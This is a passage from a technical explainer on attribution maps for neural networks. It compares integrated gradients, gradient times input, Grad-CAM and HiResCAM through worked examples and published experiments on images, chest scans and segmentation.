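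*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. Gradient times input violates this axiom in the saturation example. Integrated gradients satisfies it because it is complete, so the one feature that differs receives the whole difference in score.

Srinivas and Fleuret object that integrated gradients can give counter-intuitive results. They use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 when both inputs are 4, but 2.5 and 3.5 when both are 1.5. The score is more sensitive to x₁ at both points, yet x₂ gets the larger attribution at the second. This is a problem only if attributions are supposed to measure sensitivity. They make sense as contributions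 to the score, because x₂ has the larger coefficient along most of the path from 0 to 1.5.

It is less clear how much the averaging matters in practice. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) compared attribution methods on small fully connected networks trained on seven tabular data sets. It measured infidelity, which is high when the attributions poorly predict how perturbing the inputs changes the output. Integrated gradients had lower infidelity than gradient times input on five of the data sets, but never by more than about 7%. The two tied on one data set, and gradient times input was very slightly better on the other. This suggests that saturation isn't always the main problem with gradient times input, though it may well be a bigger one in deep image networks.

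### Features that cancel each other

Dejl and colleagues also describe a failure that averaging along a path doesn't repair. Their example is a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means that the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means that the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. If both are 1, the value entering the ReLU is −0.1. The output and both gradients are 0, so gradient times input gives zero for both symptoms. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives zero for both, because the value entering the ReLU is negative along the whole path.

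These attributions are complete, since the output is 0 both for the patient and at the baseline. They are still misleading, because the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom. Dejl and colleagues found that on average 49% of the neurons in their fully connected networks had conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods miss. However, this percentage doesn't measure how far off the final attributions are.

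Their own method, CAFE, gives every feature separate positive and negative scores, so the explanation can show evidence that other evidence cancelled out. With a middle setting for the weight given to such conflicts, it lowered infidelity from 13.81 for integrated gradients to 11.89 on a set of home-loan applications. On census income data, the difference was negligible (27.58 against 27.55).

### What zero means for a pixel

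If a pixel's value is zero, its attribution is zero whatever its gradient. Software often encodes black as zero, so a black pixel gets no attribution even when its blackness is evidence for the prediction.

Gradient times input gives a black pixel zero attribution even in a detector of darkness, such as y = 1 − x, where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. A black pixel produces a score of 1, but its attribution is −1·0 = 0, and the bias accounts for the entire score. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives 0, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. Deng and colleagues warn that, with a black baseline, a map will favour white pixels and neglect black ones even if the object of interest is black.

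Which shade always gets zero attribution depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the software encodes brightness from −1 for black to 1 for white. The same detector is then y = 0.5 − 0.5x, and the attribution of a black pixel becomes −0.5·(−1) = 0.5. Mid-grey pixels now always get zero instead. The detector's output for every shade is the same as before, but the attributions have changed. This matters in practice, since Ancona and colleagues used the scale from −1 to 1 for both handwritten digits and photographs.

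Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT at least let the user choose the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They use the empty background for handwritten digits, and for DNA sequences either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over many shuffled versions of the sequence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for pictures and notes that one can usually find a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero.

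It is hard to find a baseline for photographs with every desirable property. Deng and colleagues want one that lowers the score substantially, because it should represent the absence of evidence. They also want it to be about equally far from every pixel's value, so that it doesn't favour some colours. Adding the same constant to every pixel meets the second requirement but usually leaves the score about the same. Deng and colleagues suggest averaging over several randomly chosen baselines, which makes the result depend less on any single one. Ancona and colleagues note that even with averaging, every baseline is itself a possible input, so a black pixel may mean either "missing" or "black".

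### Does multiplying by the input help?

Multiplying by the image can also make the image itself appear in the map. If the gradients are pure noise of about the same size everywhere, multiplying them by a picture of a white digit on a black background gives large values on the digit and zero around it. The map then shows a sharp digit that comes entirely from the picture, not the network. Nielsen and colleagues describe the multiplication as a filter that doesn't depend on the model, and Ancona and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much of a map's sharpness comes from the original picture. This may be why gradient times input still produced recognisable outlines when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's parameters.

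The defence of gradient times input is that a contribution has to depend on the value present. In the investment example, money that nobody invested adds nothing to the final capital, however high the rate of return. This argument is convincing when zero means absence, as it does for money or for a symptom that a patient doesn't have. But zero can also mean a black pixel, which is still part of the image and can supply all of the evidence, as the darkness detector shows.

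Ancona and colleagues tested whether attributions predict how the score changes when features are set to zero. They zeroed random sets of features and compared the change in the score with the sum of those features' attributions. In one small network for handwritten digits, gradient times input predicted the effects of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did. In a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods agreed, and their predictions were nearly perfect because the network behaved almost linearly. In Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

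This supports interpreting the products as contributions in simple networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying by the input, because the comparison left out plain gradients. The tabular experiments by Dejl and colleagues come a little closer, because they include SmoothGrad, which usually doesn't multiply by the input. SmoothGrad had a higher infidelity than gradient times input on all seven data sets, with the largest gap being 28.5 to 12.9. The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input may explain some of the difference. Infidelity also measures how well a method predicts the effects of changing the inputs, so it can't show that a bright pixel should get more attribution than a dark one.

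Multiplying the gradient by the activation is easier to justify in a hidden layer than at the pixels. A zero activation after a ReLU is much closer to absence than a black pixel is. The gradient is also multiplied by features the network computed rather than by raw brightness, so the result doesn't copy the photograph directly. However, there may be no photograph that produces an all-zero activation tensor, and a classifier head with biases and ReLUs can still saturate or leave part of the score unexplained.

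## What is lost when gradients are averaged over space?

HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the channels at each cell:

H_ij = Σ_k G_kij · A_kij

Grad-CAM replaces the gradients of each channel by their mean α_k before multiplying:

C_ij = Σ_k α_k · A_kij

H and C are the maps before the final ReLU and rescaling, so their values are still comparable with the class score.

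Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM as a correction to Grad-CAM, but the formula already existed. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues had tested the same map earlier that year in *There and Back Again* (2020) under the name "linear approximation", for which they cite a 2016 paper.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the layer being explained has two channels on a two-by-two grid, and the classifier head is a single linear layer without a bias. The gradients are then the head's weights, which in this example average 1 in channel 1 and 0 in channel 2.

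| Cell | A₁ | G₁ | A₂ | G₂ | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 | 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0·1 + 2·1 = 2 | 0·1 + 2·0 = 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4·0 + 0·0 = 0 | 4·1 + 0·0 = 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0·0 + 2·0 = 0 | 0·1 + 2·0 = 0 |
| Sum | | | | | 7 | 6 |

The class score is 7. The HiResCAM map is [5, 2; 0, 0] and the Grad-CAM map is [2, 0; 4, 0], where semicolons separate the rows of the grid.

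Grad-CAM's brightest cell is at the bottom left. Both of its weights are zero, so changing its activations would leave the score at 7. The cell is bright because channel 1 is strongly active there and has large weights elsewhere.

The dummy axiom in game theory requires that a player who never changes the outcome receive nothing. According to *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021), Grad-CAM can violate this axiom when gradients vary over space, which is common in deep layers.

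In channel 2, the head gives the feature a negative weight for the class at the top left and a positive weight at the top right. The two weights cancel in the average, so the whole channel disappears from the Grad-CAM map. Draelos and Carin point out that a single weight forces each channel's contribution to the map to follow the pattern of its feature map or the exact inverse. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so a channel can only either raise the map everywhere it is active or lower it in all those places.

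Suppose training had instead produced a head with channel 1's top-left and bottom-left weights swapped, so that G₁ = [0, 1; 3, 0]. For the same activations, the score would be 13 and the HiResCAM map would be [−1, 2; 12, 0]. The Grad-CAM map would still be [2, 0; 4, 0], because the swap doesn't change the channel's mean weight. So we can't tell from the Grad-CAM map whether the network ignored the bottom-left cell or relied on it for almost the entire score.

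### The difference between the two maps

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the difference at a single cell:

H_ij − C_ij = Σ_k (G_kij − α_k) · A_kij

A channel contributes to the difference wherever it is active and its gradient differs from the channel's mean. In the example, the differences are [3, 2; −4, 0]. The −4 at the bottom left comes from channel 1, whose gradient there is 1 below its mean and whose activation is 4.

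To get the difference between the totals of the two maps, add this up over all cells. Let Ā_k be the mean activation of channel k. The deviations G_kij − α_k sum to zero over the cells of a channel, so subtracting the constant Ā_k from every activation leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ_ij (G_kij − α_k) · A_kij = Σ_ij (G_kij − α_k) · (A_kij − Ā_k) = Z · cov_k

Here cov_k is the spatial covariance of the channel's gradients and activations, which is the average over cells of the product of their deviations. It is positive if the head tends to give the feature more weight where the feature is strong, and negative if it tends to give it less. Adding up the channels gives

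Σ_ij H_ij − Σ_ij C_ij = Z · Σ_k cov_k

For channel 1, the mean gradient is 1, the mean activation is 1.5 and the mean of their products is also 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 1·1.5 = 0. For channel 2, the covariance is 0.25 − 0·1.25 = 0.25. Multiplying the sum of the two covariances by the number of cells, 4, gives 1, the difference between 7 and 6.

Channel 1 has zero covariance, and Grad-CAM assigns it the correct total contribution to the score, 6, but puts most of it in the wrong place. All 6 comes from the top-left cell, but Grad-CAM puts 2 there and 4 at the bottom left. A correct total therefore doesn't guarantee that the contribution is in the right cells. Rescaling removes the total from the finished heatmap, so a viewer needs to know the difference at each cell.

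A thought experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues helps explain where the misplaced weight comes from. In it, an extra layer multiplies each channel by an adjustable number, currently set to 1. The derivative of the score with respect to channel k's number is Σ_ij G_kij · A_kij, and each cell's product is its share of the sum. If the layer instead adds an adjustable number, currently 0, to every activation in the channel, the derivative is Z·α_k. This is the score's sensitivity to a uniform change in the channel, and Grad-CAM's weight is based on it.

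Multiplying a channel's activations strengthens a feature only where it is already present, while adding to them also introduces it where it is absent. In the top-right cell, for example, channel 1 has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 1, so that gradient contributes nothing to HiResCAM. In Grad-CAM, it raises the channel's mean gradient from 0.75 to 1, which makes the other cells brighter.

### HiResCAM with one fully connected layer

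HiResCAM is exact if one applies it to the last convolutional layer's output and a single fully connected layer follows. Draelos and Carin's proof takes only a few lines. The class score is

y = Σ_ij Σ_k w_kij · A_kij + b

Differentiating with respect to any activation gives its weight, so G_kij = w_kij. Substituting this into the definition of HiResCAM gives H_ij = Σ_k w_kij · A_kij, which is the inner sum in the score. Hence

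y = Σ_ij H_ij + b

The values in the map are therefore the terms that the network adds up, one for each cell. This property is stronger than completeness, because setting all the activations at cell (i, j) to zero lowers the score by exactly H_ij, regardless of the activations in other cells. In the example, zeroing the top-left cell lowers the score from 7 to 2, and zeroing the bottom-left cell leaves it at 7.

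The bias b doesn't appear in the map because it doesn't depend on the activations. Draelos and Carin consider this appropriate, since the bias is the same for every image and so can't explain anything specific to one image.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at the product of each coefficient and its feature value. HiResCAM computes the same kind of product for the last layer of the network and groups the products by location.

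Grad-CAM replaces these weights with their mean in each channel, so its map is exact for a different network, one whose head gives each channel the same weight at every position. In the example, that head would have weights of 1 throughout channel 1 and 0 throughout channel 2, and its score would be 6.

One can also derive HiResCAM from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player's share is the average of what they add when they join each possible group of the others. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats the cells as players and the network's output as the payoff, and sets the activations of absent cells to zero. With a linear head, a cell adds H_ij whichever other cells are present, so H_ij is its Shapley value. For other heads, Cai reaches the same formula by approximating the output as a linear function around the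 actual activations. The result is only as accurate as that approximation, which has to hold even when most of the cells are absent.

### When the two methods give the same map

If global average pooling comes before the fully connected layer, as it does in standard ResNets and DenseNets, every gradient in a channel equals w_k/Z, as with CAM. The factor G_kij − α_k is therefore zero at every cell, and the two maps are identical. Both are also exact, because this head is a special case of a single fully connected layer in which all positions in a channel share one weight.

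The maps agree even if the layers after the pooling are nonlinear. Such a head receives only the mean of each channel, and a small increase in an activation has the same effect on that mean at every cell. All the cells of a channel must therefore have the same gradient, although their contributions needn't add up to the score. So whether the maps agree and whether HiResCAM is exact are separate matters:

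| What follows the explained layer | Same map? | HiResCAM exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer | Yes | Yes |
| Average pooling, then several layers with ReLUs | Yes | Not in general |
| One fully connected layer | Not in general | Yes |
| Several fully connected layers with ReLUs | Not in general | Not in general |
| More convolutional layers with ReLUs | Not in general | Not in general |

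HiResCAM is both exact and different from Grad-CAM only for the networks in the third row. Draelos and Carin had to build such networks for their experiments, replacing the pooling at the end of a ResNet and a DenseNet with an extra convolutional layer and a fully connected layer. Cai notes that global average pooling is also standard in ResNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and the Swin Transformer, so choosing between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM makes no difference to maps of their final features either.

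However, users can easily pick the wrong layer. Cai points out that a normalisation layer and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. The gradient at the raw output of the convolution is zero wherever that ReLU is off, so if a channel passes the ReLU at 10 of 49 cells, its gradients are equal at those 10 cells and zero at the other 39. Grad-CAM then weights every cell by 10/49 of the full gradient, including the 39 whose values the ReLU discarded. HiResCAM gives this channel no credit at those 39 cells, but it isn't exact here either, because its products leave out the constant that the normalisation layer adds to each channel.

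Two people could therefore both report a comparison "at the last convolutional layer" of the same ResNet, but one would find identical maps after recording the activations after the ReLU, and the other would find different maps by recording them before it.

### Earlier layers and other outputs

Whether the gradients are averaged also matters for attribution maps at earlier layers, even in a network with global average pooling. The ReLUs in the later layers are on in some parts of the image and off in others, so a channel's gradients vary with position.

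Rebuffi and colleagues use the averaging of gradients to explain why Grad-CAM works badly at earlier layers. The features there are less specific to a class, so a channel may respond to both a cat and a dog. Suppose a fur channel has an activation of 4 at one cell on the cat and one cell on the dog, and the gradients of the "cat" score at those cells are 2 and −1. HiResCAM gives 8 for the cat and −4 for the dog. If these are the only two cells, the mean gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives 2 for both animals because the activations are equal and averaging has removed the difference between the gradients.

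They tested the methods with the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on the right object or within 15 pixels of it. With each method at its best layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% and linear approximation 90.2%. But at most layers, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scored 69.6%. When maps from several layers of a VGG-16 were combined, Grad-CAM scored 80.6% and linear approximation 86.9%. These scores measure localization rather than faithfulness, but they are what one would expect if averaging removes class information from the earlier layers.

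The output being explained can also make the gradients vary across the image. In semantic segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, and the output to explain might be its labelling of one patch of road as a painted marking. The score for that patch depends only on cells whose activations can reach it through the remaining layers, so the gradients are zero at cells too far away. Averaging gives those cells the same weight as the relevant ones, so Grad-CAM may highlight similar features anywhere in the picture.

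*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes unwanted effects of this averaging in a map for road markings in a driving scene. Keeping a separate gradient for each cell produced a more meaningful map. "More meaningful" is a judgement about how one map looks, but the argument about distant cells doesn't depend on it.

### Limits of the guarantee

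With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for HiResCAM. One problem is saturation, which affects HiResCAM just as it affects gradient times input. In the two-by-two example, let s be the old score, and add a second layer that stops the new score from rising above 4:

y = s − ReLU(s − 4)

Since s is 7, the new score is 4 and all the gradients are zero, so both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce an empty map. Yet setting the top-left cell to zero would lower the new score to 2.

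*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* remedies this by applying integrated gradients to the deep feature map, usually starting from zero activations. As the activations grow from zero to their actual values, s rises from 0 to 7, and the new score rises with it only for the first 4/7 of the way. The average gradients are therefore 4/7 of the original weights. The contributions are about 2.86 at the top left and 1.14 at the top right, which add up to 4, and the bottom cells still contribute nothing.

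With any head, HiResCAM still gives a value of zero to a cell whose activations don't affect the score, because their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM can give such a cell a nonzero value, even with a linear head. A cell's lack of influence can be easy to check from the next layer's weights, for instance if they are all zero for that cell.

Cai suggests that averaging may still be better because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while the activations reliably preserve the layout of the picture and so can determine the shape of the map. This argument can't apply when a single fully connected layer follows, because the gradients are then the learned weights themselves. It is more plausible when many layers follow, but the activations show where a feature occurs, and the network may use the feature in only some of those places.

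Even when HiResCAM is exact, it measures contributions relative to a baseline of zero activation. Suppose the convolutional layers produced values 1 higher throughout channel 1, and the head had a bias of −4 to compensate. Every picture would get the same score as before, but the HiResCAM map in the example would change from [5, 2; 0, 0] to [8, 3; 0, 0]. Each map correctly lists the terms of its own head's sum. Zero is a natural baseline after a ReLU, but less so in EfficientNet and the Swin Transformer, where the activations just before the pooling can be negative.

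Finally, the guarantee applies to cells, not pixels. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-type network whose first fully connected layer ignores the bottom 9 rows of a 14 by 14 grid of cells. Those rows cover 64% of the image when the grid is enlarged to match it. But the cells in the top five rows have receptive fields that extend well down the image, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the score. HiResCAM correctly gives zero to all nine ignored rows of cells, but in the enlarged heatmap those zeros also cover about 90 rows of pixels that can affect the score.

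## Does Grad-CAM highlight places the network does not use?

Grad-CAM can highlight places the network does not use, and the clearest evidence comes from the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Researchers usually don't know which parts of a picture a network uses, but this network has no working connections to the bottom of the picture, so anything a map highlights there is a mistake.

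### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a VGG-16 without its last pooling step. In the first fully connected layer, they kept the weights for the lower nine of the 14 rows of cells fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score. The masked network's top-ranked class was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

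They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of the other, which avoids the seam. The lower animal can activate the same channels as the upper one, but it cannot contribute to the score.

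The table shows the norm of the enlarged map within the hidden strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49% (the square root of 0.24, the strip's share of the map's area).

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
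| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Grad-CAM scored a little under half of what an even map would. All the methods except HiResCAM give each channel a single weight for the whole image. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute this weight without gradients, by measuring how the network's score changes when they mask the picture with a channel's feature map or switch the channel off. They still did almost as badly as Grad-CAM, so the problem isn't specific to averaging gradients. Any single weight per channel applies to activations in the hidden strip as well as to those in the visible part.

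XGrad-CAM scales each channel's weight so that the channel's total contribution is correct up to a constant factor. It did no better than Grad-CAM, because a correct total can still be spread over the wrong cells.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to score zero because the network's design makes the gradients in the lower nine rows zero. The test also doesn't measure whether a map is right in the visible part, so a map that highlighted only the top-left corner of every picture would get a perfect score.

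### What the theorem says

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a much simpler network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a max-pooling step and a single linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. The network is untrained, and its filters and remaining weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive at every cell whose image patch isn't completely black, including cells in the ignored half. Their lower bound on this value is higher for brighter patches and for networks with more filters.

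The final ReLU is essential to this result. Grad-CAM computes a channel's weight from gradients in the upper half but multiplies it by activations everywhere. Flipping the sign of every random weight in the linear layer would flip the sign of the map before the ReLU, so the value there at an ignored cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM doesn't leave the ignored half blank, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM generally favours that half.

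Its assumptions are also narrow. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the random weights by citing research in which some networks stay close to their initial state during training. They defend the single linear layer by noting that it has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each channel before its linear layer, so that layer cannot exclude half of the grid, and Grad-CAM is exact for this design.

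The trained VGG network is better evidence, but it is an extreme case. Ordinary training rarely produces nine rows of weights that are exactly zero, so we can't infer from the percentages in the table how large the error is in a typical network.

### The opposite error in HiResCAM

HiResCAM's enlarged map has the opposite error, because it is blank over some pixels that can affect the score. Interpolation extends the values of the top five rows of cells a little further down, but the map is still blank from pixel row 89 to the bottom, which is 61% of the image. Pixels in 82 of these blank rows, more than a third of the image, can affect the score.

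The discrepancy comes from the cells' receptive fields. In the last block of a VGG-16, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. Each of the block's three convolutions combines a cell with its neighbours on every side, which widens the receptive field by 32 pixels. With the earlier layers included, the receptive field measures 196 by 196 pixels, but the enlarged map gives each cell a patch of only 16 by 16. The patch for a cell in the fifth row covers pixel rows 65 to 80, but the cell's value can depend on pixels as far down as row 170, just above the hidden strip.

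Grad-CAM places its cells on the image in the same way, so its maps are no more precise about pixels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues count only highlighting in the bottom 54 rows as an error, which is fair to Grad-CAM because the network may have used the pixels above them.

### Differences on ordinary photographs

Even in an ordinary network, one can compare a map with the terms the network adds up if a single linear layer follows the explained layer. Draelos and Carin did this for modified versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes. They measured the Euclidean (L2) distance between each map and the cells' contributions. For the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero.

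HiResCAM could not have done worse than Grad-CAM in this comparison, because it is exact on these networks. The distances are useful only for measuring how much averaging changes the map, and they have no natural scale. They also don't match what people notice, since crowd workers saw the biggest difference in focus for sofas, the class with the smallest distance.

In that crowd study, five workers answered three questions about each of the 250 pairs of maps: which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. They chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder in all 20, and as more focused in 18. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's area as bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%.

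Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM expands the highlighted area by overemphasizing a few channels. The whole feature map of such a channel then appears in the heatmap, and it may happen to cover more of the object.

Averaging can also make the highlighted area smaller. For potted plants, workers judged HiResCAM's area to be bigger more often than Grad-CAM's, by 68% to 22%. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, the Grad-CAM map highlights just the plant, while the HiResCAM map shows that other parts of the picture also raised the score. Someone using Grad-CAM to check whether this network relies on the background would miss the problem that HiResCAM reveals.

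### Chest scans

Such a mistake matters more in medicine, where the map may influence whether a doctor trusts a prediction. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) trained a network, AxialNet, to detect 80 kinds of abnormality in 36,316 chest scans. AxialNet runs a ResNet-18 and a few extra convolutional layers on each slice of a scan, uses one linear layer to compute a score per slice, and averages these scores. The averaging only divides every weight by the number of slices, so HiResCAM still reproduces the terms of the overall score exactly.

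For some findings, such as honeycombing of the lung, both methods gave reasonable maps. For others, including "groundglass" (a hazy area in the lung), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin suggest that these abnormalities, which look light grey, may activate channels that respond to that colour. The heart is an even lighter grey than the lung tissue next to it. If the head gives such a channel high weights only over the lungs, Grad-CAM applies their average everywhere and so highlights the heart too.

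They conclude that the network did use the lungs, but it is certain only that the network used the feature-map cells over the lungs. Each cell in a ResNet-18's final feature map has a receptive field 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the 420-pixel slices. A cell over the lung can therefore also use information from the heart, and HiResCAM would still place that cell's contribution over the lung.

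They also measured what they call OrganIoU, the share of each map's highlighted values that fell in organs where the abnormality can occur. They measured it for AxialNet with ordinary training and for a version trained with a "mask loss", an extra penalty on positive contributions from other organs.

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| With mask loss | 21.4 | 27.6 |

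The two methods barely differed after ordinary training. The gap in the second row is larger partly because the penalty was computed from HiResCAM maps. Still, the extra training moved the cells' contributions towards the right organs, and someone who looked only at Grad-CAM would have seen almost no improvement. Grad-CAM scored higher in a smaller experiment with a version of AxialNet whose ResNet started from random weights (15.1, against 14.1 for HiResCAM).

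In one case, the network trained without the mask loss correctly predicted hardened arteries in an overweight patient, but the more accurate HiResCAM map highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the artery. This suggested that the network was using body fat as a shortcut. Its scores were consistent with that, since it gave the overweight patient a probability 170% above the average but gave a thinner patient with obvious signs of the disease a probability only 108% above it. With the mask loss, the thinner patient's probability rose to 157% above the average. Two patients can't establish the cause, but comparing their scores tests the suspicion without relying on another heatmap.

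### Finding the object or explaining the prediction

Whether Grad-CAM's broader maps are a flaw depends partly on their use. Weakly supervised segmentation aims to outline objects using a classifier trained only on labels such as "dog". Researchers turn the classifier's maps into rough outlines, then use these to train a segmentation network. A map that covers only the dog's face would give a poor outline of the dog, even if the classifier used only the face.

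Grad-CAM did slightly better on this task in Draelos and Carin's PASCAL experiment, which measured intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the true outline divided by the area covered by either. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% overall and HiResCAM scored 29.1%. With the DenseNet variant, the scores were 29.4% and 28.9%, and HiResCAM was ahead in 9 of the 20 classes. For birds, it led by 31.4% to 25.4%. So averaging helps in some cases, but it isn't a reliable way to fill in an object.

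Draelos and Carin reject both localization and such overlaps as tests of an explanation method, but they accept that if a method is known to be faithful, its overlap can reveal something about the classifier. They take the low scores of their own networks as a sign of some reliance on the background. But a low overlap alone does not show this, because a network that used only a cat's face would also have a low overlap with the whole cat. One would need to know how much of the map lies outside the object.

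*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) draws a similar distinction in work on segmentation. It notes that methods built to explain predictions may highlight the background, whereas segmentation needs the complete object. Its method adds up positive gradients from several layers and averages them within regions with similar features, assuming that each region belongs to one object. On the PASCAL training images, it reached a mean intersection over union of 60.12%, compared with 46.51% for CAM. It improves the score by spreading importance to parts of the object that the classifier may not have used, which helps segmentation but would be an error in an explanation.

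Training can also make a classifier's Grad-CAM maps fit the object better. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a gate that multiplies the features at each cell by a number between 0 and 1 before the network averages them. They trained the gate to be open inside boxes drawn around the objects and closed outside them. On photographs of birds, a measure of how well the maps match the boxes rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while classification accuracy stayed at about 75%.

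Grad-CAM's averaging removes the gate from the map almost entirely. Suppose the gate is 0.9 at a cell on the bird and 0.1 at a cell on a branch. With the gate held fixed, the gradients at the two cells differ by a factor of nine. HiResCAM would keep that difference, but Grad-CAM gives both cells the channel's mean gradient. The branch can therefore look as important as the bird if its features are equally strong, even though the network has mostly suppressed the branch's features.

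The better maps must therefore come mainly from changes in the features, and experiments by Liang and colleagues support this. When they trained the gate in the same way but let the classification bypass it, the measure still reached 0.683.

### Recent comparisons in other fields

Some recent studies compare the two methods on networks for which they cannot differ. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) converted malicious programs into images and classified them with MobileNetV2. Their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, scaled from 0 to 1, differed by 0.00000004 on average. Their network averages each channel right after the explained layer, so the maps should be identical on a grid of any size, and a difference this small is consistent with rounding. Bhavikatti and Stamp instead attribute it to the small size of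 the 7 by 7 grid and suggest that HiResCAM redistributes importance at a finer scale. The agreement doesn't show that either map is exact, because two further layers with a ReLU between them follow the averaging.

*Digital pathology of the living brain* uses HiResCAM to explain diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans. It rejects Grad-CAM, arguing that averaging discards the spatial structure and that this is disastrous for brain structures that occupy less than 1% of the volume. This is somewhat overstated, since Grad-CAM loses the positions of the gradients but keeps those of the activations. HiResCAM also can't show such small structures in enough detail. The study's maps have 6 by 7 by 5 cells before enlargement, so each of the 210 cells covers about 0.5% of the volume, and a structure of that size might fill only one cell.

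*Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* cautions that HiResCAM and related methods don't always highlight the diagnostically relevant region, and that their maps can vary substantially between networks trained for the same task. Neither observation proves the maps wrong. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ.

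A larger study of chest X-rays helps separate the faults of the map from those of the network. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on images from one American hospital and tested it on images from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. The network averages each channel before a linear layer, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging gradients, and its map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. On 520 findings from the second American hospital, the map's highest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined only 57.5% of the time. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point succeeded 88.8% of the time. HiResCAM would have missed as often as Grad-CAM because it would have given the same maps.

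Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its map is plausible. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and used this to try to distinguish correct alarms from false ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. At the original hospital, the maps scored 0.484, while the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold scored 0.646. On the Vietnamese images, the maps improved to 0.618, but the distance from the threshold still scored higher, at 0.685.

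The difference was large enough to matter in practice. On the Vietnamese images, 56.6% of the network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half of the alarms with outputs furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting alarms by their maps raised the rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

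## What other ways are there to pool gradients over space and channels?

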